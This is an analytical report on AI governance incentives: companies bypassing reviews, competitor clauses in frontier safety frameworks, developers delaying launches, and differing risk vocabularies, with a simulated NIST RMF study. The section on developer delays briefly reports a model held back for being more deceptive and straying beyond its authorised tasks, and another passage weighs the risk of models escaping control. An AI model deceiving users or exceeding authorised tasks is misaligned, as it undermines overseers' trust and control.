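The oldest good evidence from AI work comes from interviews held in late 2019, almost four years before the first frontier safety frameworks. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on fairness and accountability in AI at 19 organisations. Eleven of them did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance evaluations. Most of the 26 saw a mismatch between what their company said it wanted and what it rewarded individuals and teams for doing.

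Part of the trouble was that staff in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, which did not measure the harms they had prevented. Some argued instead that it was cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after it. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. This was a clever tactic because it made managers think about a future embarrassment while they could still avoid it. It also fits interviewees' accounts that their employers mostly acted only when journalists, regulators or other outsiders pushed them.

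Rakova and colleagues recruited many interviewees through other interviewees, and people who volunteer for ethics work may be especially likely to think that their company undervalues it. Companies have also created many more paid governance jobs since 2019. But recent surveys suggest that companies still often put deadlines ahead of this work.

In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% of the 202 respondents, all senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, had a formal AI governance policy. Yet 47% knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster, according to *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026). This looks like decoupling, with a deadline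 as the immediate cause.

Neely's summary leaves it slightly unclear whether the 47% is of all respondents (about 95 people) or only of those whose companies were testing or using AI agents (about 86). Either way, it is a lot of large companies. A bigger limitation is that Neely describes the bypassing as having happened "at some point", so a company that skipped one review in 200 counts the same as one that skips most of them. The figure could also be too low, because respondents could report only what they knew about, and 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

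According to Neely, formal assurance reviews found problems in 92% of cases, and companies changed deployment decisions as a result. That figure probably overstates how often a review is worth having, because EY sells such reviews and "problems" could include trivial ones. Even so, the rate is high enough that companies are probably skipping some reviews they need.

In an earlier poll, from March, EY (2026) found that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI. Few products need exhaustive vetting, so this is less worrying than it sounds. The poll's finding that 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight is more worrying, because many of those projects had presumably received no vetting at all.

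### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Competition adds to the pressure inside each company. The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that US business leaders considered competitors' moves the biggest external pressure to adopt AI. A bank that spends an extra month testing its loan software risks losing customers to a bank that doesn't. Companies that sign an industry code are similarly tempted to free ride, but a careful company may lose business to competitors even without a code.

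Some frontier developers have written safety frameworks that let them change their requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause before version 3.0, under which Anthropic would also have urged the US government to regulate.

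The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a rival releases a model that will explain how to make a dangerous virus. If OpenAI keeps blocking such questions as strictly as before, it may turn away legitimate biologists, while anyone planning an attack uses the rival's model. OpenAI then loses customers, and with them some of its influence over how the industry develops, without making anybody much safer. A framework that made no allowance for competitors could also put its owner at such a disadvantage that the owner would abandon it. Having a rule for that situation, with a duty to announce the change, is better than improvising.

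The main objection comes from Stelling and colleagues, who warn that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers block 99% of dangerous requests and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. The other three could all drop to 70% and truthfully say that they were still more protective than the fourth. If the fourth then improved to 80%, the other three would have the weakest safeguards in the industry, and they could stay at 70% unless their clauses also obliged them to return to 99%.

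The condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this. But each company would judge its own effect on risk, and several effects that each look negligible can add up. Each company would also have to assess a rival's safeguards from outside, while standing to gain from finding them inadequate.

The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest for misuse, where one careless developer may be enough to give an attacker what they need. It hardly applies to the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. If a rival's model has a 1% chance of escaping, releasing a second model with an independent 1% chance nearly doubles the probability that at least one escapes. A sensible clause for relaxing safeguards would therefore cover only misuse, and only the kind of help the rival's model already gives.

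Stelling and colleagues favour having companies state the maximum risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, partly because outsiders could then see when a company weakened its standards. A company could still include a competitor clause, but to use it, the company would have to say openly that it was exceeding its own limit. Stelling and colleagues say that such clauses could cause the collective decline, but they do not claim that this has happened.

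### When developers accepted a delay

Frontier developers sometimes put safety ahead of a launch date. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The decision was costly because OpenAI had already paid to train the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

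OpenAI's loss was limited, though, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195*. The faults would also have annoyed customers, who don't want an agent that lies to them or does things they never asked for. OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety standards may therefore have favoured the same decision. A better test would be a model that customers loved but that endangered only other people.

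Anthropic's delay is closer to that test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

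In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a training delay of six weeks or more at one of the leading companies postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its competitors don't have to stop.

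The delay could still be worthwhile, because Anthropic could use six weeks to make its models harder to steal or better behaved. This would reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as before. But by that estimate, one company can do little about the pace of AI by slowing down alone, which is the best argument for agreements that bind competitors too.

Both cases are evidence that developers will sometimes give something up for safety, but they are much weaker evidence about the developers' frameworks. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in its February policy change, then delayed its own training in November anyway, so the text of its policy would have been a poor guide to what it did. Its chief executive announced the delay, and we can't tell from this case whether a safety reviewer could have forced the same delay on an unwilling chief executive.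 Outsiders also don't know how many other models had doubtful results and were released on schedule.

Both companies could also withstand a delay, which a company that copied their frameworks might not be able to do. A smaller developer that depends on one launch to raise its next round of funding could adopt the same wording and still be unable to wait six weeks.

### What might change the incentives

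There is some evidence that good governance might pay for itself, in which case organisations would need no other incentives to adopt it. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes an EY and Oxford Economics survey of 1,754 business and government leaders. Only 6% had what EY considers full control of their AI agents, meaning that they could monitor most or all of the agents, detect problems and recover from them. The survey links such controls with reported savings. However, well-run organisations probably both save more money and have better controls, which could explain the link. EY also sells help with building these controls. With only about 105 organisations in the fully controlled group, it would take a careful comparison to tell whether the controls themselves produce savings.

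The remedy with the best evidence is protected time for prevention, and that evidence comes from chemical plants and an oil refinery. In 1991 Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, and that its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Mechanics were so busy repairing breakdowns that they had no time to prevent them. A team at the company turned a simulation of the problem into a role-playing game. Staff ran an imaginary plant and discovered that planned maintenance raised costs at first, then lowered them. About 1,200 people had played the game by the end of 1992.

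Repenning and Sterman report that direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Pumps also became reliable faster at the plants that took part. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, which used the same game, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Managers had seen this happen in the game, so they carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 on a fix that its members had known how to make for eight years. It stopped the refinery burning off butane and saved $1.5 million a year.

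These results are impressive, but plants weren't assigned to the programme at random, and the figures for Lima come largely from people involved in it. BP also announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, which must have made those who stayed more focused. At Du Pont, corporate cost-cutting later took people away from the work, because a plant with few breakdowns appears to have more mechanics than it needs.

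An AI team could copy the principle by reserving its eight hours of testing and not letting the manager responsible for launches reassign them. It should expect fewer updates at first and tell senior managers so in advance. The arrangement is most likely to last where failures hurt the company itself, as they did at Du Pont. If they mainly harm people outside the company, the savings that kept the programme going at Lima may never appear.

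Tying release criteria to pay or promotion addresses the incentive more directly, but the evidence for it is thin. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees wanted performance reviews to recognise their work, and a few already had paid roles in which it counted. Nobody seems to have compared AI teams that are paid this way with similar teams that aren't. A bonus for having no incidents also rewards people for not reporting them, and the engineers in the "liars' club" hid defects even without a bonus. It would be safer to reward actions taken before anyone knows the outcome, such as finishing a review before the launch date was set, or reporting a failed test of one's own system. Promotion committees could also ask who repaired a candidate's last project after the candidate moved on.

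Customers can give suppliers an immediate reason to carry out reviews by refusing to buy without evidence of them. In Christmann and Taylor's survey of Chinese suppliers, those whose customers monitored them complied more fully with a quality standard. Many AI companies and users would be unprepared for such a demand. Grant Thornton found that 78% of nearly 1,000 US business leaders lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. But customers, like developers, have little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people. A hospital will ask whether an AI tool misreads scans, but probably not whether the underlying model could help somebody build a weapon.

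Insurance could turn the risk of a rare loss into an annual bill. Suppose a company has a 1% annual chance of a $50 million loss from an AI failure. A fair premium would be $500,000, before the insurer's costs and profit. If proper testing halves the risk, the premium should fall by $250,000, and a manager can weigh that saving against $150,000 spent on testing. The benefit of prevention then appears in the accounts even in years without a failure.

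Insurance can encourage companies to follow the framework only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones. Nuclear insurers can use INPO's assessments, but AI insurers have few past claims to learn from, and the models they insure change every few months. Insurance also does little to prevent catastrophes large enough to bankrupt the insured company, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Even for ordinary losses, the manager deciding whether to skip a test won't see the cost of the premium unless the finance department, which usually pays it, charges it to the team that owns the system.

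## Does a shared vocabulary make a framework easier to transfer?

An insurer that wants to charge careful companies less has to compare their risks, which is hard if one company calls a fault "severe" and another calls the same fault "moderate". Warnings between organisations raise the same problem. Suppose a supplier tells a bank that the loan software it provides has a severe fault, and the bank's rules require staff to switch off any system with one. The bank can act within the hour without learning how the supplier tests its software, provided both mean roughly the same thing by "severe".

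People who want common terms for AI risk hope for this on a larger scale, with staff in different jobs and organisations able to compare risks, pass on warnings and reuse each other's procedures. The idea has some support. Disputes over how to define an infection made English hospital staff distrust their own figures, and executives in the AAA-ICDR Institute's survey ranked collaboration between legal, technical and business teams as the main mark of good AI governance. But Kolo's work on the NIST AI RMF suggests that an organisation can know a framework's terms without adopting it.

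### Cooperation without agreement

Groups can often work together even when they disagree about what their shared terms mean. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes one way this happened at a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, in the early twentieth century. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how environmental change drives evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared, and many of the trappers who supplied animals wanted money. Grinnell gave collectors standard instructions for recording where, when and in what surroundings they caught each animal. Trappers could follow these instructions without caring about evolution, and Grinnell still got specimens he could use as evidence.

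Star and Griesemer used the term *boundary objects* for things such as the specimens and standard records, which were loose enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. Maps of California were another example. Amateur collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline, so everyone could locate the same places.

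Galison (1997), in *Image and Logic*, was more interested in groups that work side by side. Traders without a common language often develop a pidgin, a simplified language that is good enough for trade. Galison argued that scientists and engineers do something similar, and called the places where this happens *trading zones*. One was the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar during the Second World War. Its physicists thought about microwaves in terms of electromagnetic fields, and its engineers in terms of circuits. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned to turn the results of difficult field calculations into simple equivalent circuits, which engineers could use in their designs without following the theory.

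A pidgin is harder to copy than a form because its meaning comes from the work people did together. Suppose an insurer's head of claims, IT manager and compliance officer meet every month to discuss their AI assistant's mistakes. After six months, they may have a clear idea of what they mean by a "bad letter". Another company that copied their rules would get the phrase but not the dozens of cases that gave it meaning.

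Both accounts come from historical cases in which cooperation succeeded, so they can't show how often loose terms cause trouble. Star (2010) also complained, in *This is Not a Boundary Object*, that many people who borrowed the idea concentrated on the looseness. In the original account, each group also makes a precise version of the loose common one for its own work, and people move back and forth between the two.

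### What developers mean by "critical"

Frontier developers use many of the same terms but often mean different things by them. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
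| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Critical" | Not one of its levels | The higher of two levels, for unprecedented threats | The main level, for severe harm |
| "Tracked" | Not one of its levels | A category of risk that OpenAI monitors | A lower level, for significant but not severe harm |
| Baseline for measuring help with biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023 (for novel weapons) | The tools available in 2021 (for known weapons) | A world without generative AI |
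| Thresholds for cyberattacks | None | Two | One |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could create unprecedented new routes. Google's "critical" is therefore closer to OpenAI's "High" than to its "Critical". Microsoft's framework complicates the comparison further because it has four levels, with "critical" at the top and "high" just below it.

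The baselines matter because each new generation of AI makes the next one look less important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous project with the tools of 2021, 20% with the best model of 2023, and 30% with a new model. The new model triples the team's chances compared with 2021 but raises them by only half compared with 2023. Two companies could agree on all three numbers and still disagree about whether the model gives significant help, because they use different baselines.

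Thresholds for automated research have a similar problem with costs. Anthropic counts its models as able to replace its researchers if they could do so at up to about five times the cost. Google requires "approximately comparable" costs. If a research team costs $10 million a year and an AI system could do the same work for $40 million, the system would meet Anthropic's cost condition but probably not Google's.

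Even a single company's wording can have two meanings. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, one threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could have meant doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. These are very different, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. In April the company clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. In its example, if developers normally achieve a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms in a year, they would have to achieve an 81-fold gain in a year to reach the threshold.

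Companies also define the same term differently for different readers. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A model that might help someone kill 200 people would probably not pose a catastrophic risk in that sense, but it would under SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the document it wrote for regulators.

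### One test result at three companies

In a hypothetical test, a developer asks science graduates with no specialist training to work through 20 stages of making a known biological weapon, using harmless substitutes. On average, they complete four stages without AI and 12 with a new model that has no safeguards during the test.

OpenAI would probably rate the model High, because 12 stages instead of four looks like meaningful help for novices. It would not rate the model Critical on this evidence, because the weapon is not new and people did the laboratory work. With a High rating, OpenAI would have to secure the model during development and withhold its release until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

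To classify a model with the same result, Google would also need to estimate how much harm the graduates could do. The model would reach a critical level if the extra expected harm were severe, and only a tracked level if it were significant but not severe. Google's glossary does not define "severe harm". At the critical level, Google would need a safety case, which is a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before it released the model. It also recommends fairly strong security for the weights at that level. At the tracked level, it would still assess the remaining risk and need internal approval for a release, but not a safety case.

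A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain a weapon *and deploy it*. The test covered only making the weapon, so Anthropic would need more evidence or would have to assume that the model could also help with deployment. Reaching the threshold might change little, because Anthropic already plans to maintain the protections it lists for that threshold, including filters on dangerous requests and controls on who can bypass them. If Anthropic released the model and judged it significantly more capable than those it had already publicly analysed, it would also have to publish a new analysis.

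The three companies could easily end up with similar safeguards, but they would have trouble communicating the result by label, especially if they included Microsoft. OpenAI counts the graduates as novices, but under Microsoft's levels, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, someone with a science or engineering education is "medium-skilled".

A real case from cybersecurity shows a bigger difference. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra. It then began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The attack on Hugging Face was a reason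 for these measures too, along with the possible Critical rating.

Google has only one cyber threshold, which a model like Astra would probably have passed earlier. Passing it would require safeguards against misuse before an external release, but not for internal use or further development. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, though the company addresses some other risks through its rules for users and separate documents. A safety officer at either company who heard only that Astra was "critical" could easily misunderstand how serious the finding was.

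OpenAI also described what the model could do. According to its *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped Astra could discover new weaknesses in many hardened systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. A competitor can compare that description with its own tests even if it uses different names for its levels.

### The NIST framework at an imaginary lender

Within an organisation, a common framework should make it easier for the person who notices a problem to tell someone who can fix it. Simons and Broniatowski examined this by simulating a consumer lender, with GPT-5.5 answering as a top executive, an executive in charge of one business line, a middle manager, or the owner of a single AI system.

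Each simulated employee dealt with either the loan-scoring model or the writing assistant for loan officers, in one of three hard cases. In the first, the lender had refused a borderline applicant with a weak justification. In the second, lending patterns suggested that a legally protected group was getting worse treatment, but it was unclear why or who should answer for it. In the third, staff had drifted from the intended workflow and relied too heavily on the system. Five runs of each combination produced 30 responses per role and 120 in total.

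The scoring rubric gave most items a mark from 0 to 2. Simons and Broniatowski measured whether the framework had worked across the organisation by taking the lowest of four scores: whether the employee turned the RMF into suitable work, identified who was responsible, produced something useful to people at another level, and connected it to someone with the authority to act. This meant the overall score was low if a warning never reached a decision-maker, even if the controls were excellent.

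All 120 responses got full marks for turning the framework into local tasks, but the results for governance value depended heavily on rank. A task had governance value if it improved the lender's ability to notice, decide or correct something.

| Simulated role | Translated the RMF into local tasks | Full governance value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Business-line executive | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
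| Middle manager | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to executives' authority, not to better reasoning. A system owner is more likely to see a problem first, but usually can't suspend the system or pay to fix it. The message also has to change on the way up to cover what Simons and Broniatowski call "so what, and now what?" A system owner might report that loan officers overrode the model in 9% of cases, up from 4%. An executive needs to know that the lender may be treating applicants unfairly, and what decision would stop it.

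Results also varied between the hard cases. Full governance value appeared in 28 of 40 responses about possible discrimination, 16 of 40 about the weak justification, and 13 of 40 about drift and overreliance. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that people throughout a lender already associate a disparity between groups with fair-lending rules, legal exposure and harm to customers. This is the study's best evidence that common terms help. But the term is familiar partly because disparities have legal consequences, and those consequences may matter more than the term itself.

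### Why the framework fitted one system better

Of the 22 responses that got full marks for plausibly reducing risk, only five were about the writing assistant. Simons and Broniatowski explain the gap by how well the framework fits each system as people actually use it. They judged the fit complete in all 60 responses about the scoring model, but in only 33 of the 60 about the assistant.

A scoring model gives the lender obvious things to check and change. Staff can compare its predictions with later defaults, see whether refusal rates differ between groups, and change the cutoff score for refusing an application.

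The assistant has no such score. Suppose it drafts an accurate summary of a loan application, but puts a missed payment in the first sentence and the applicant's new job in the last. A busy loan officer reads the first sentence, stops looking at the original file, and refuses the loan. The summary would pass an accuracy test. To fix the problem, the lender would have to change how officers work, perhaps by having them write their own assessment before they see the draft.

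Thirty responses about the assistant had full governance value. Of these, five of the 11 with a complete fit got full marks for reducing risk, and none of the 19 with an incomplete fit did. When the assistant's users had gradually come to rely on it too much, 16 of 20 responses had a complete fit, but none of the 20 got full marks for reducing risk. The simulated staff could describe the problem but had no convincing way to correct it.

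### How much the simulation can tell us

A language model both gave and scored the answers, so the five runs of each combination are not evidence from five lenders. Simons and Broniatowski therefore limit their statistical claims to the scored responses. They also describe the rubric as a tool for developing theory, not a validated measure.

Risk reduction and governance value are not the only results that move together by construction. Within each role, the same number of responses received the top mark for working across the organisation, for governance value and for "visible value", which was judged separately. Simons and Broniatowski warn against treating these as three independent findings. The perfect result for top executives is also partly built in, because the rubric rewards a connection to authority and the prompt gave the executives authority.

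The simulated staff never spoke to one another, which is a more serious limitation for the question of vocabulary. Nobody received the system owner's warning, so the scoring model had to judge whether a hypothetical executive would have found it useful. Every response also used the RMF. Without a comparison group that had no framework, or one in which each role used its own terms, the study can't show whether the common terms helped.

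Simons and Broniatowski argue that real companies might do worse, because the simulated staff knew unusually well who did what. That is plausible, but real employees also have advantages. A system owner with no formal authority can call an executive, explain the problem twice and bring in a colleague who can explain it better.

### Precondition or cover?

Shared terms are most useful when someone has to compare organisations. Google and Anthropic both refer to a RAND scale that rates a company's security from 1 to 5 by how capable an attacker it could resist. For AI that can fully automate AI research, both recommend roughly level 4. A reader can see that they agree on how much security is needed and that neither has promised it unconditionally. Google says that the whole field must adopt this level of security, and Anthropic lists it among the industry-wide recommendations that it can't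 commit to following alone. Without the common scale, a reader would have to work out how far they agree by comparing two long lists of security measures.

Google says it follows RAND's goals and principles but not its list of concrete measures, and it has added its own intermediate level, 2+. Two companies could therefore both claim level 4 on RAND's scale and protect their models quite differently.

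OpenAI now wants common thresholds as well. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards work before their models passed agreed limits. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one test of whether a model has reached a limit. This would make it easier to agree on which models a rule covers, but perplexity doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and the proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

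Critics can answer that shared terms make different practices look alike, so outsiders stop asking questions. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Two developers could both call their remaining risk acceptable even if one had spent months trying to break its safeguards and the other had spent a week. Anthropic's recommendations ask developers for a "strong argument" that their systems are safe, but the company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

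A shared vocabulary can also hide differences between departments in the same company. Simons and Broniatowski point out that the most visible parts of adopting the RMF, such as meetings, dashboards and policies, are also the easiest, while slowing a launch or taking power away from a manager is harder. If every department describes its work in the RMF's terms, the board may conclude that they all manage risk in the same way when they have only learned to write similar reports. The departments would then have the sort of legitimacy that Meyer and Rowan thought organisations get from having the expected structures.

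The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Comparison requires common terms or a reliable way to translate between different ones, but cooperation often doesn't. Grinnell and the trappers worked together using a standard record, without a common theory. Shared terms hide differences when nobody can check them against what they describe. A biologist at the museum could check a label against the animal, but an outsider who reads that a developer's risk is "acceptable" usually can't examine the risk itself.

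Examples would probably be more useful to an organisation adopting a framework than a longer glossary. A developer could publish ten past test results, the level it assigned to each, what it did next, and the most similar case that it assigned a different level. Another company could classify the same results itself and see where it disagreed. Some results would be too dangerous to publish in full, but developers could share those privately. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that NIST connect each activity in the RMF to the decision it should improve, the person who interprets the evidence, and the person with the authority to act.

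### What a field study would have to measure

Simons and Broniatowski want to repeat their test with people or real teams, use several raters, and vary how experienced the organisations are at governance. Such a study would also have to separate the effect of a shared vocabulary from the effect of authority to pause a system. Researchers could randomly assign lending teams to four groups: one would learn the vocabulary, one would let its system owners pause a system, one would do both, and one would change nothing. If the vocabulary helped only the teams whose system owners could also pause a system, a company would waste its money by buying the training alone.

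The researchers would first need to know whether people apply the terms in the same way. They could give executives and system owners the same 50 incidents and ask them to classify each one separately. Simple agreement would be a poor measure, because if both groups call 90% of incidents "acceptable", they would be expected to agree 82% of the time by chance. The researchers would have to subtract that chance agreement.

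The researchers would then have to follow real warnings through the company, because counting meetings or completed forms would not show how people understood or handled them. For each warning, the sender and the receiver could separately write down what it meant and what should happen next. The researchers would record how long the warning took to reach someone who could act, what that person decided, and whether loan officers then changed what they did.

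Finally, they would have to measure harm, for example by asking outside reviewers to re-examine a random sample of refused loans from every group. They couldn't rely on the number of problems staff reported, because people who have just learned a name for a problem may report it more often even if it is becoming rarer. The study would also need to run for a year or more, since most staff will use a new vocabulary in the weeks after training, whether or not it helps them.
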